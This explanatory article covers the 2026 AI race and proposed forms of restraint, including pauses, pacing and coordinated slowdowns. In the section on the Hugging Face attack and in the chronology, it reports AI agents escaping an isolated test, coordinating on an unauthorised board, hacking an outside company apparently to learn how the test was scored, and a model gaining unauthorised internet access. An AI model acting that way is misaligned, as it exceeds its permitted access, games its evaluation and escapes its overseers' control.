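# Competition among AI developers and whether they can hold back for safety

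## The AI race and the forms of restraint proposed for it

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the states behind them, to build the most capable AI systems first. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, and much more forcefully since the summer of 2026, researchers, politicians and some of the developers themselves have called for restraint, which means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than one could, for the sake of safety. The proposals range from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide ban, and people arguing about them often use the same word for different proposals.

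### Who competes, and for what

The four largest American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Meta also builds large models. Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their chief executives have said they can accept other companies having the most advanced models, as the technology columnist M.G. Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

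Siegler writes that AI developers are racing for talent, the best models, the top scores on tests, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. They also compete for money. Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026 in the largest initial share offering in history, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times, so it now has to satisfy public shareholders as well as customers.

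The American and Chinese governments have a different stake, since they treat AI as a source of national power. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the competitors, told Congress in writing that "America must win the global AI competition", as the L.A. Times reported in *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). The U.S. government can also slow the race. It restricts exports of advanced chips, and by August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release.

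### Why safety work needs time

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The main technical defence against it is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of this work can only begin once a model exists. Researchers have to observe how it behaves, find out why it misbehaves and try corrections, ideally before anyone uses it to build the next model.

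Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint on the grounds that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity, and that they will fail without it. He thinks that handing alignment research to AI systems would help a great deal, but that those systems would need time too.

How much time a company has for safety work depends on its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the company's present capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Safety work and capability work also draw on the same compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models).

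The time could shrink further if AI systems begin designing and building their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that AI was not yet doing this work fully autonomously. By August, Claude was doing most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself and says it used its own models to make the ratings. According to Inc. Russia, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the 26% figure in a letter to the prime minister.

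The institute worries about even partial automation. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss may carry over into the next generation of models.

Some academics think the alarm is overdone. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, called the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not see much cause for concern, since progress might or might not speed up. The term is also used loosely. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, credits recursive self-improvement for the company's faster releases, but he is referring to AI that helps scientists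 design, train and debug new models, which is much less than a system that builds its successor alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The attack had run from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune.

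OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also reported that about 700 had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

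The economic damage was minimal, but the combination of misbehaviour and coordination alarmed Amodei. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as an attack on a rival.

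In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin credits a run of incidents and researchers' warnings with moving a once abstract risk to the centre of public debate. That debate had begun before the attack, as Anthropic had published its own argument for a coordinated slowdown five weeks earlier.

### What "slowing down" can mean

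If a company has finished training model A and could start training model B tomorrow, its position under each main proposal would be roughly as follows.

| Form of restraint | Training model B | Selling model A | Using A in-house to build B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release delay | Can start tomorrow | Not yet | Allowed |
| Pause on training | Not until a set date or condition | Allowed | Depends on the terms |
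| Pacing | Allowed, once the company has taken the required time and passed the required checks | Allowed, subject to safeguards | Allowed, perhaps after a wait |
| Leaving the race | The company gives it up, whatever rivals do | Allowed | No longer relevant |
| Permanent ban | Illegal for every company the law covers | Depends on where the law draws the line | Illegal |

A release delay holds a finished model back from the public while development continues inside the company. It can keep the model out of the hands of criminals, but the race in capability continues because the company can use the model to help develop the next one the same day. The UK institute says that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of those models may never reach the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company's internal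 test, so a rule about public release would have done little to prevent the attack.

Reporters sometimes confuse delaying a model's release with delaying its training. A Business Times article said first that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model, and later that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The later statement is correct. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, while small-scale research inside the company continued, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

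A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity. The best-known proposal for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI that July.

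Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to show the dangers that matter now, so nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. This is a fair point about alignment experiments, but the signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditing, which did not require stronger models.

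Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei describes it as ensuring that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they do. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is a small example. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In the running example, the company could not use A to improve B's capabilities during the wait, but it could use A for security and safety research if it had judged A safe to run internally.

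Pacing AI development can include limited pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the essay accompanied the announcement that his company had put off a training run. That delay is a pause of one activity at one company, while Amodei rejects a halt to AI development in general.

A company can go further and leave the race, never training B even though its rivals will train their own versions. Carlsmith gives several reasons a company might do this, including a refusal to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. The company could still publish safety research for the remaining developers to use.

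A permanent ban would take the decision away from companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Carlsmith objects that an indefinite shutdown leaves open how alignment research on real systems would continue and who could approve the next step. He also has doubts about one big pause, since the race might resume unchanged afterwards. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a workable way to meet them.

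### Alone or together

Unilateral restraint means that one actor holds back regardless of what its rivals do. Carlsmith calls one version "burning a lead". A company that is three months ahead can hold back for six weeks, spend the time on safety and still be in front. This has the advantage that nobody else has to agree. But the company can only do this until its lead is gone, and rivals who keep going still pose whatever danger it was trying to avoid.

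Collective restraint means that several rivals hold back together, through agreement, law or enforcement. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue for it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain.

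A national law can bind every company in one country but not their foreign competitors. Amodei accepts this limit and argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition permitted.

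Some of this disagreement is about who would pause. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first disappears if China stops too. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a good question for any opponent of a pause, because a better agreement could resolve an objection to stopping alone but not an objection to stopping at all.

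### Chronology

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause; no leading developer complies.
- **30 May 2023:** Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen AI companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds.
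- **22 October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.
- **4 June 2026:** Anthropic argues for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.
- **July 2026:** Employees of leading AI companies call for pacing in a public statement.
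- **11–13 July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI says it has paused part of the training of its newest models.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing; Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse its direction within nine hours.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access.
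- **25 September 2026:** The United States announces a channel with China for reporting AI incidents.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces the delayed training run and the 14-day wait; hours later Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.
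- **1 December 2026:** Huang testifies before Congress, and Lifland publishes his call for a pause and an international deal.
- **Early December 2026:** The latest frontier model is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*.

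## How researchers, companies and states push one another

A company that wants to slow down has to persuade its engineers, who can take jobs elsewhere, its investors, who expect growth, and its government, which wants it to stay ahead of China. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. They think the same is true of countries, and that as a result all of them, acting in good faith, move faster than any of them thinks wise.

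AI experts consider competition one of the technology's gravest risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. This figure is an average of opinions, and the bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough. When the experts assumed some practical precautions, the figure fell to 10% or less, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons stayed above 10%. The experts seem to have thought that people could reduce the risk from racing.

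### Why researchers keep building

Researchers benefit from working quickly even when they fear the consequences. Most scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first, and someone else may publish the same result during a three-month safety review. The largest experiments also need more compute than a university can buy, so in practice anyone who wants to work on the most capable models has to join one of a few competing companies.

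Many of the people who decide how fast Anthropic's models improve will also be richer if the models improve quickly. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested shares before tax, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. The company had about 5,300 employees in September. Sacra's figure is an outside estimate, but the incentive would exist even if the figure were much too high. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the seven co-founders are worth more than $20 billion each and have pledged to give 80% of their personal equity to charity. That would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

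Researchers who think the work is dangerous often defend their part in it by saying "if I do not build it, someone worse will". The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Someone will build the system about as soon whether or not I take part.
2. Whoever took my place would be less careful, and my care changes what the company does.
3. My work does not speed up the race by enough to cancel that benefit.
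4. I could not reduce the risk more by doing something else.

The first premise is often true of one engineer at a large company, which could fill the job within weeks. It is less true of someone whose ideas other laboratories would need a year to find. Everyone else relies on this premise too. If 500 researchers each stay because the other 499 would carry on, each may be right that leaving alone would not stop the work, but they are wrong to call the system inevitable, because the company could not build it on schedule if they all left.

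Whether the second premise holds depends on the person's job. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. He also says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He has stayed at Anthropic. The premise applies fairly well to him, because his job is to find faults in models before they do harm. It applies less well to someone who makes pretraining more efficient and has no say in when a model is ready.

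A simple example shows how the third premise can fail. Suppose a careful researcher joins the more careful company and lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 9.8%. If her work also makes a rival hurry, raising the rival's chance from 10% to 10.3%, she has made the world slightly more dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the argument does not work without some view of them.

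On the fourth premise, a researcher could instead test models for a government, do safety research outside the frontier companies, or organise colleagues who share the same worry. These options usually pay less. That does not make the argument wrong, but people should check it more carefully than usual when its conclusion also makes them rich. The argument gives some safety researchers a good reason to stay, but it is a weak general justification for building AI.

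### What companies gain from speed

Customers favor the newest models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop paying at any time. The price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar's data, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A company that released no new model for half a year would be selling an old one against cheaper models of roughly the same quality.

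Customers can weaken safeguards as well. Anthropic began to relax some of the launch protections on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained that the models refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, and blocking harmless work is a flaw in a safeguard. But customers notice a wrongful refusal at once and may never learn about a disaster that a refusal prevented, so their complaints mostly favor looser safeguards.

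Companies may also believe that an early lead compounds. If today's best model speeds up work on the next one, a company that is a month ahead now could be several months ahead next year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, interprets the company's prospectus as resting on this idea. It says that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this would expect to lose much more than a few weeks of sales by waiting. The market so far does not support this belief, since Yeni Şafak reports that neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has kept the lead among paid models for long.

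Anthropic gives another reason for staying at the frontier: making AI safer requires building more powerful AI. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this a paradox, because the company also says that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Anthropic's view has some merit, because some faults appear only in strong models. But this is a reason to have access to strong models for study, not necessarily to build them first.

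### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company before fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price, including $10 billion each for Google and Nvidia. Several of the seven sell Anthropic chips or cloud services, so they stand to profit from its growth as both shareholders and suppliers.

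Anthropic told investors that safety could cost them money. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, it concedes that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" while less constrained rivals move ahead, as Yeni Şafak reports. It calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and says it has to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety. The prospectus gives no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety during one sample week in July. This is a poor measure of the total effort, since much safety work needs people more than chips, but it does show that other research used most of the compute that week.

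Anthropic also presented safety as an asset. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company said a failure to manage AI risks could damage its brand and its results. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, it described its mission as an advantage in hiring and warned that competitive pressure could pull it away from that mission. So a shareholder who cares only about money has some reason to want Anthropic to be careful, but only while the reputation for care earns more than the care costs. Reducing catastrophic risk may well cost more than it earns shareholders, because they would bear only a small part of the harm.

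Ordinary shareholders cannot use their votes to make Anthropic develop AI faster. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many shares the public owns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An independent trust can elect most of the board, although thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Public investors can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and harder to pay staff in stock.

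Anthropic's financial commitments matter more than the votes. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion that the company has promised to pay for chips and data centres, whether or not it uses them. Broader counts reach $800 billion or $900 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November sales are expected to bring in about $105 billion more. It could easily survive a quarter of weak sales, but not several years of low growth, because it signed those contracts expecting to sell far more than it does now.

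Anthropic still announced a delay to its next training run eleven days after the listing. It had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the delay went further than he expected, though only for weeks. The company had already angered part of the safety movement. In the week of the listing, safety advocates urged people in an open letter to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". Two days before the announcement of the delay, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as losing allies that had helped to make it.

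### What states gain from speed

Governments want AI for military strength and economic growth, and they fear that a rival will get both first. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks they are mainly competing for a system so capable that it would give one country an advantage no other could match. If leaders believe such a system is possible, they will see coming second as a disaster, and they may rush even if there is only a small chance that a rival is ahead.

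The two leading powers also have their own reasons to avoid binding limits. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so Chatham House sees little for it to gain from a binding treaty. The institute thinks China cannot accept inspections that would let outsiders see its models and how its companies train them. Other countries worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology, which makes them less keen on strict rules. France and Germany lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, citing competitiveness.

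President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI. He said on 26 September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his resistance among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with profit and competition from China. He has accepted measures that do not slow development, such as a voluntary accord with six companies and a new channel with China for reporting incidents.

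### How the pressures join up

A company that slows down can lose staff as well as sales. Researchers who want to work on the strongest model may leave for a rival that has it, and those who stay see their shares grow more slowly. The new hires then help the rival move faster. But researchers sometimes leave over safety instead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a company with more emphasis on safety, and Anthropic still uses that reputation to recruit.

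Investors can punish a company for falling behind even if they have no view about safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. Estimates of its value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the time it published its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak. thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to disappointing models and a strong new one from OpenAI. General doubts about AI stocks were also growing, so this episode is not a clean test of what happens to a company that waits for safety reasons. But customers would see little difference between a company that deliberately delayed a model and one that released a disappointing model.

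One company's fundraising puts pressure on its rivals. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI hurried to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI has nevertheless put off its own listing, perhaps for more than one reason. The company cited its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan, and Yeni Şafak reports that it wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

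Executives cite China when they oppose rules, as Huang did when he told Congress that America must win, and officials cite it when they decline to impose any. Each group strengthens the other's case, and neither has to show that China would catch up. Governments have difficulty checking because, as Chatham House points out, regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Governments therefore depend largely on the competing companies to learn how close the race is. Some executives object to using China this way. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

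These links can trap people who agree with each other. In a hypothetical example, Ana is a researcher at a company called Northlab, and she, its board and their government would all like frontier training everywhere to go at half its present speed.

Ana thinks about resigning. Northlab could replace her in two months, and the next model would arrive perhaps a week late. She would lose $3 million in unvested shares and her say in how the company tests the model, so she stays.

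Northlab's board then considers waiting six months before its next training run. Its nearest domestic rival is three months behind, so the rival would have the better model for the last three months of the wait. The board expects that customers and some of its best engineers would then leave. It decides to wait only two weeks and asks the government for a law that binds all developers.

The government's advisers think, but are not sure, that the rival country's companies are eight months behind. Northlab's own executives have spent years telling legislators that the rival country must not win. Ministers do not know whether that country would slow down too. They fear an election fought over who gave away the lead, and they order a study.

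All three wanted a slower race, but none of them slowed by more than two weeks. Each one's decision makes it harder for the others to slow down. Without a law that also binds its rival, the board would have to slow down alone. Ana's resignation would achieve almost nothing while the board keeps going. Because she and her colleagues stay, Northlab keeps improving quickly, which gives the foreign government a reason not to wait either.

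Some changes would weaken the pressure to race. If 40 of Northlab's 60 most senior researchers threatened to leave together, the company could not replace them in two months, and the board might face a long delay whatever it decided. A law that made every domestic company wait six months would remove the board's fear of its domestic rival. If foreign companies kept up the same pace, the country would still be two months ahead when the wait ended. But persuading Ana, the board and the ministers more firmly that speed is dangerous would change very little, because they already believe it.

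### Leaders who negotiate abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of why governments get stuck like this. He described international negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with each other, but each also needs enough support at home to carry out the deal. That support can come through a formal vote or the quiet consent of powerful groups. Putnam called the set of deals that would win it a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

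Domestic pressure can stop a deal that both leaders want. Suppose two governments are negotiating how long developers must wait between generations of frontier models. The first country's president would accept up to six months, but its legislature, under pressure from companies and investors, will approve two at most. The second country needs at least three months, because a shorter wait would not be worth letting inspectors into its data centres. The two leaders might agree on four months, but the legislature would reject the agreement. If an accident or a public campaign raised the legislature's limit from two months to four, any wait between three and four months would become possible without either leader changing their mind.

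A leader can also block a deal that people at home would accept. Putnam noted that the chief negotiator usually has a veto, since nobody can ratify an agreement that the negotiator refuses to make. The United States looked partly like this in the autumn of 2026. The heads of several leading developers had asked for a slower pace, and senators from both parties were advancing forms of oversight, but the president remained opposed. Even so, Congress might not have approved a real limit, because oversight is easier to support than delay.

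A leader who lacks the support to pass a policy at home can sometimes get it through as part of an international agreement. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Each policy had domestic supporters who were too weak to win alone, and the international agreement helped them prevail. A president who wanted to restrain AI companies could similarly argue that China had accepted limits in exchange for the limits at home.

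Weak support at home can also help a government bargain. A president who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept only two months can ask the other side to make the concessions. Each government therefore has a reason to exaggerate how stubborn its own public and companies are, which can make an achievable deal look impossible.

### Whether states are racing to superintelligence

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the assumption made so far that governments rightly believe they are in a race. He argues that American talk of a race with China to superintelligence goes well beyond the evidence about what the Chinese government is trying to do. Chinese policy has put much of its emphasis on using AI throughout the economy, which is a different aim from building one overwhelmingly powerful system first.

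If he is right, the usual objection to restraint, that China would get there first, rests on a guess about Chinese intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had also argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric makes rivals more suspicious and cooperation harder, and can help start the race it describes. A Chinese official who hears American leaders promise to win the race to superintelligence has good reason to recommend a Chinese programme, even if there was none before.

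Chatham House takes the opposite view and calls artificial general intelligence or superintelligence the key goal of the competition. It cites Chinese AI investment on course for $98 billion in 2025 and private investment in the United States reaching $110 billion. This evidence is inconclusive, because a country would also spend heavily if it wanted better factories and hospitals. Official statements are inconclusive too. When the two governments announced talks in September 2026, Washington called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters and The Express Tribune.

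Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the Chinese government, American companies still face Chinese competitors. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and it can try to build frontier models for profit even if China has no national plan for superintelligence. His argument also relies on evidence up to 2025, and governments can change their aims quickly when a technology starts to look decisive. The argument mainly weakens the claim that a hostile state is certain to use any pause to seize superintelligence, and it does not refute the claim that foreign companies would use a pause to catch up.

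### Pressure towards caution

Staff can also push their employers and governments to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that introduced many of the terms used in that autumn's debate. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

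An early version of the list had 1,171 names, and the number had passed 1,200 by the next day. Of the first twenty people listed, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta, one at the smaller developer Thinking Machines, and none at SpaceXAI. Most of the twenty are senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so their employers are a poor guide to how the other signatories divide between companies.

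The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted the option to slow down later rather than a pause. The signatories set no date and no capability level at which companies should stop. Signing therefore put no one's salary at risk, and a person who thought a slowdown would never be necessary could sign in good conscience.

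The statement may still have had an effect. An executive who privately wants a slower race may assume that other companies do not. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, meaning that people at each company would know that people at the others were worried too, and that the others knew this as well. Politicians could also see from the statement that a request for limits would have supporters inside the industry, and such domestic support can make a foreign agreement easier to approve.

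Others went further and resigned. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", according to the website The State of AI. In September Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so his warning is hard to explain by a financial motive. On the day of Anthropic's listing he joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI systems, a much stronger demand than anything in the July statement.

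Some people who stayed in the industry also want an actual slowdown, not just the option of one. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". He thinks people must coordinate to slow it down to survive, and that no single actor is willing to stop alone.

The effect of the resignations is hard to judge. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of Coxon's departure, and the leaders of several rival companies endorsed it. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, and Amodei had signed the July statement, so he was already moving in that direction. Resigning also has a drawback, because if the most worried people leave, those who remain to make the decisions are less worried on average.

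### The "race to the top"

Amodei claims that competition can make companies safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says the term does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. A company adopts a responsible practice, and some researchers choose to work there because of it. Amodei says he asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that published safety techniques spread because rivals can use them.

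There is at least one good example of one company's commitment leading to another's. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's recruiting story is harder to assess because he gives no figures or named cases, and the head of a company is likely to remember the times when others followed. Practices also spread to Anthropic from other companies. Axios reports that Anthropic introduced a way of monitoring business customers without storing their data that was very similar to one OpenAI had recently previewed.

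thezvi accepts that the recruiting effect is real and usually good, though he worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His main objection is that Anthropic runs two races at once. To pull others towards better safety practices it tries to lead in capability, and its progress makes the others race towards superintelligence as well. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so a world in which everybody copied them while moving faster would not be a good bargain.

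Amodei agrees with part of this. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, though it still works less powerfully for others, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi focuses on the strategy still working for companies that are not in the lead, since this suggests that Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its good influence. Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy as a whole.

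The dispute is over whether rivals copy burdensome safety practices as well as easy ones. Letting in evaluators means giving up some secrecy and accepting some inconvenience, and OpenAI promised to do it almost at once. But thezvi says the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Postponing a training run is a much greater sacrifice. When Anthropic postponed one in November, OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing industry-wide limits, arguing that a company that is more cautious on its own will lose out to those that are not.

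## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Even if a company loses out by being cautious alone, as OpenAI's leaders say, it could be racing for either of two reasons. It might want to race whatever its rivals did, most of all if they slowed down, because it could then pull far ahead. Or it might be glad to slow down with them, and race only because it expects them to keep going. Companies that would like to slow down together mainly need to trust each other, whereas those that want to race regardless would break any promise that nobody could enforce.

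### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes these situations by how each side ranks the outcomes. The following rankings matter most here for two rivals that can each race or hold back.

| Game | One side's ranking, best first | What an agreement has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | Make cheating unprofitable |
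| Stag hunt | Both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | Convince each side that the other will comply |
| Deadlock | Race alone; both race; both hold back; hold back alone | Change what that side wants |

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. An agreement to hold back would help both, but each would gain by breaking it, so it would need inspections and penalties.

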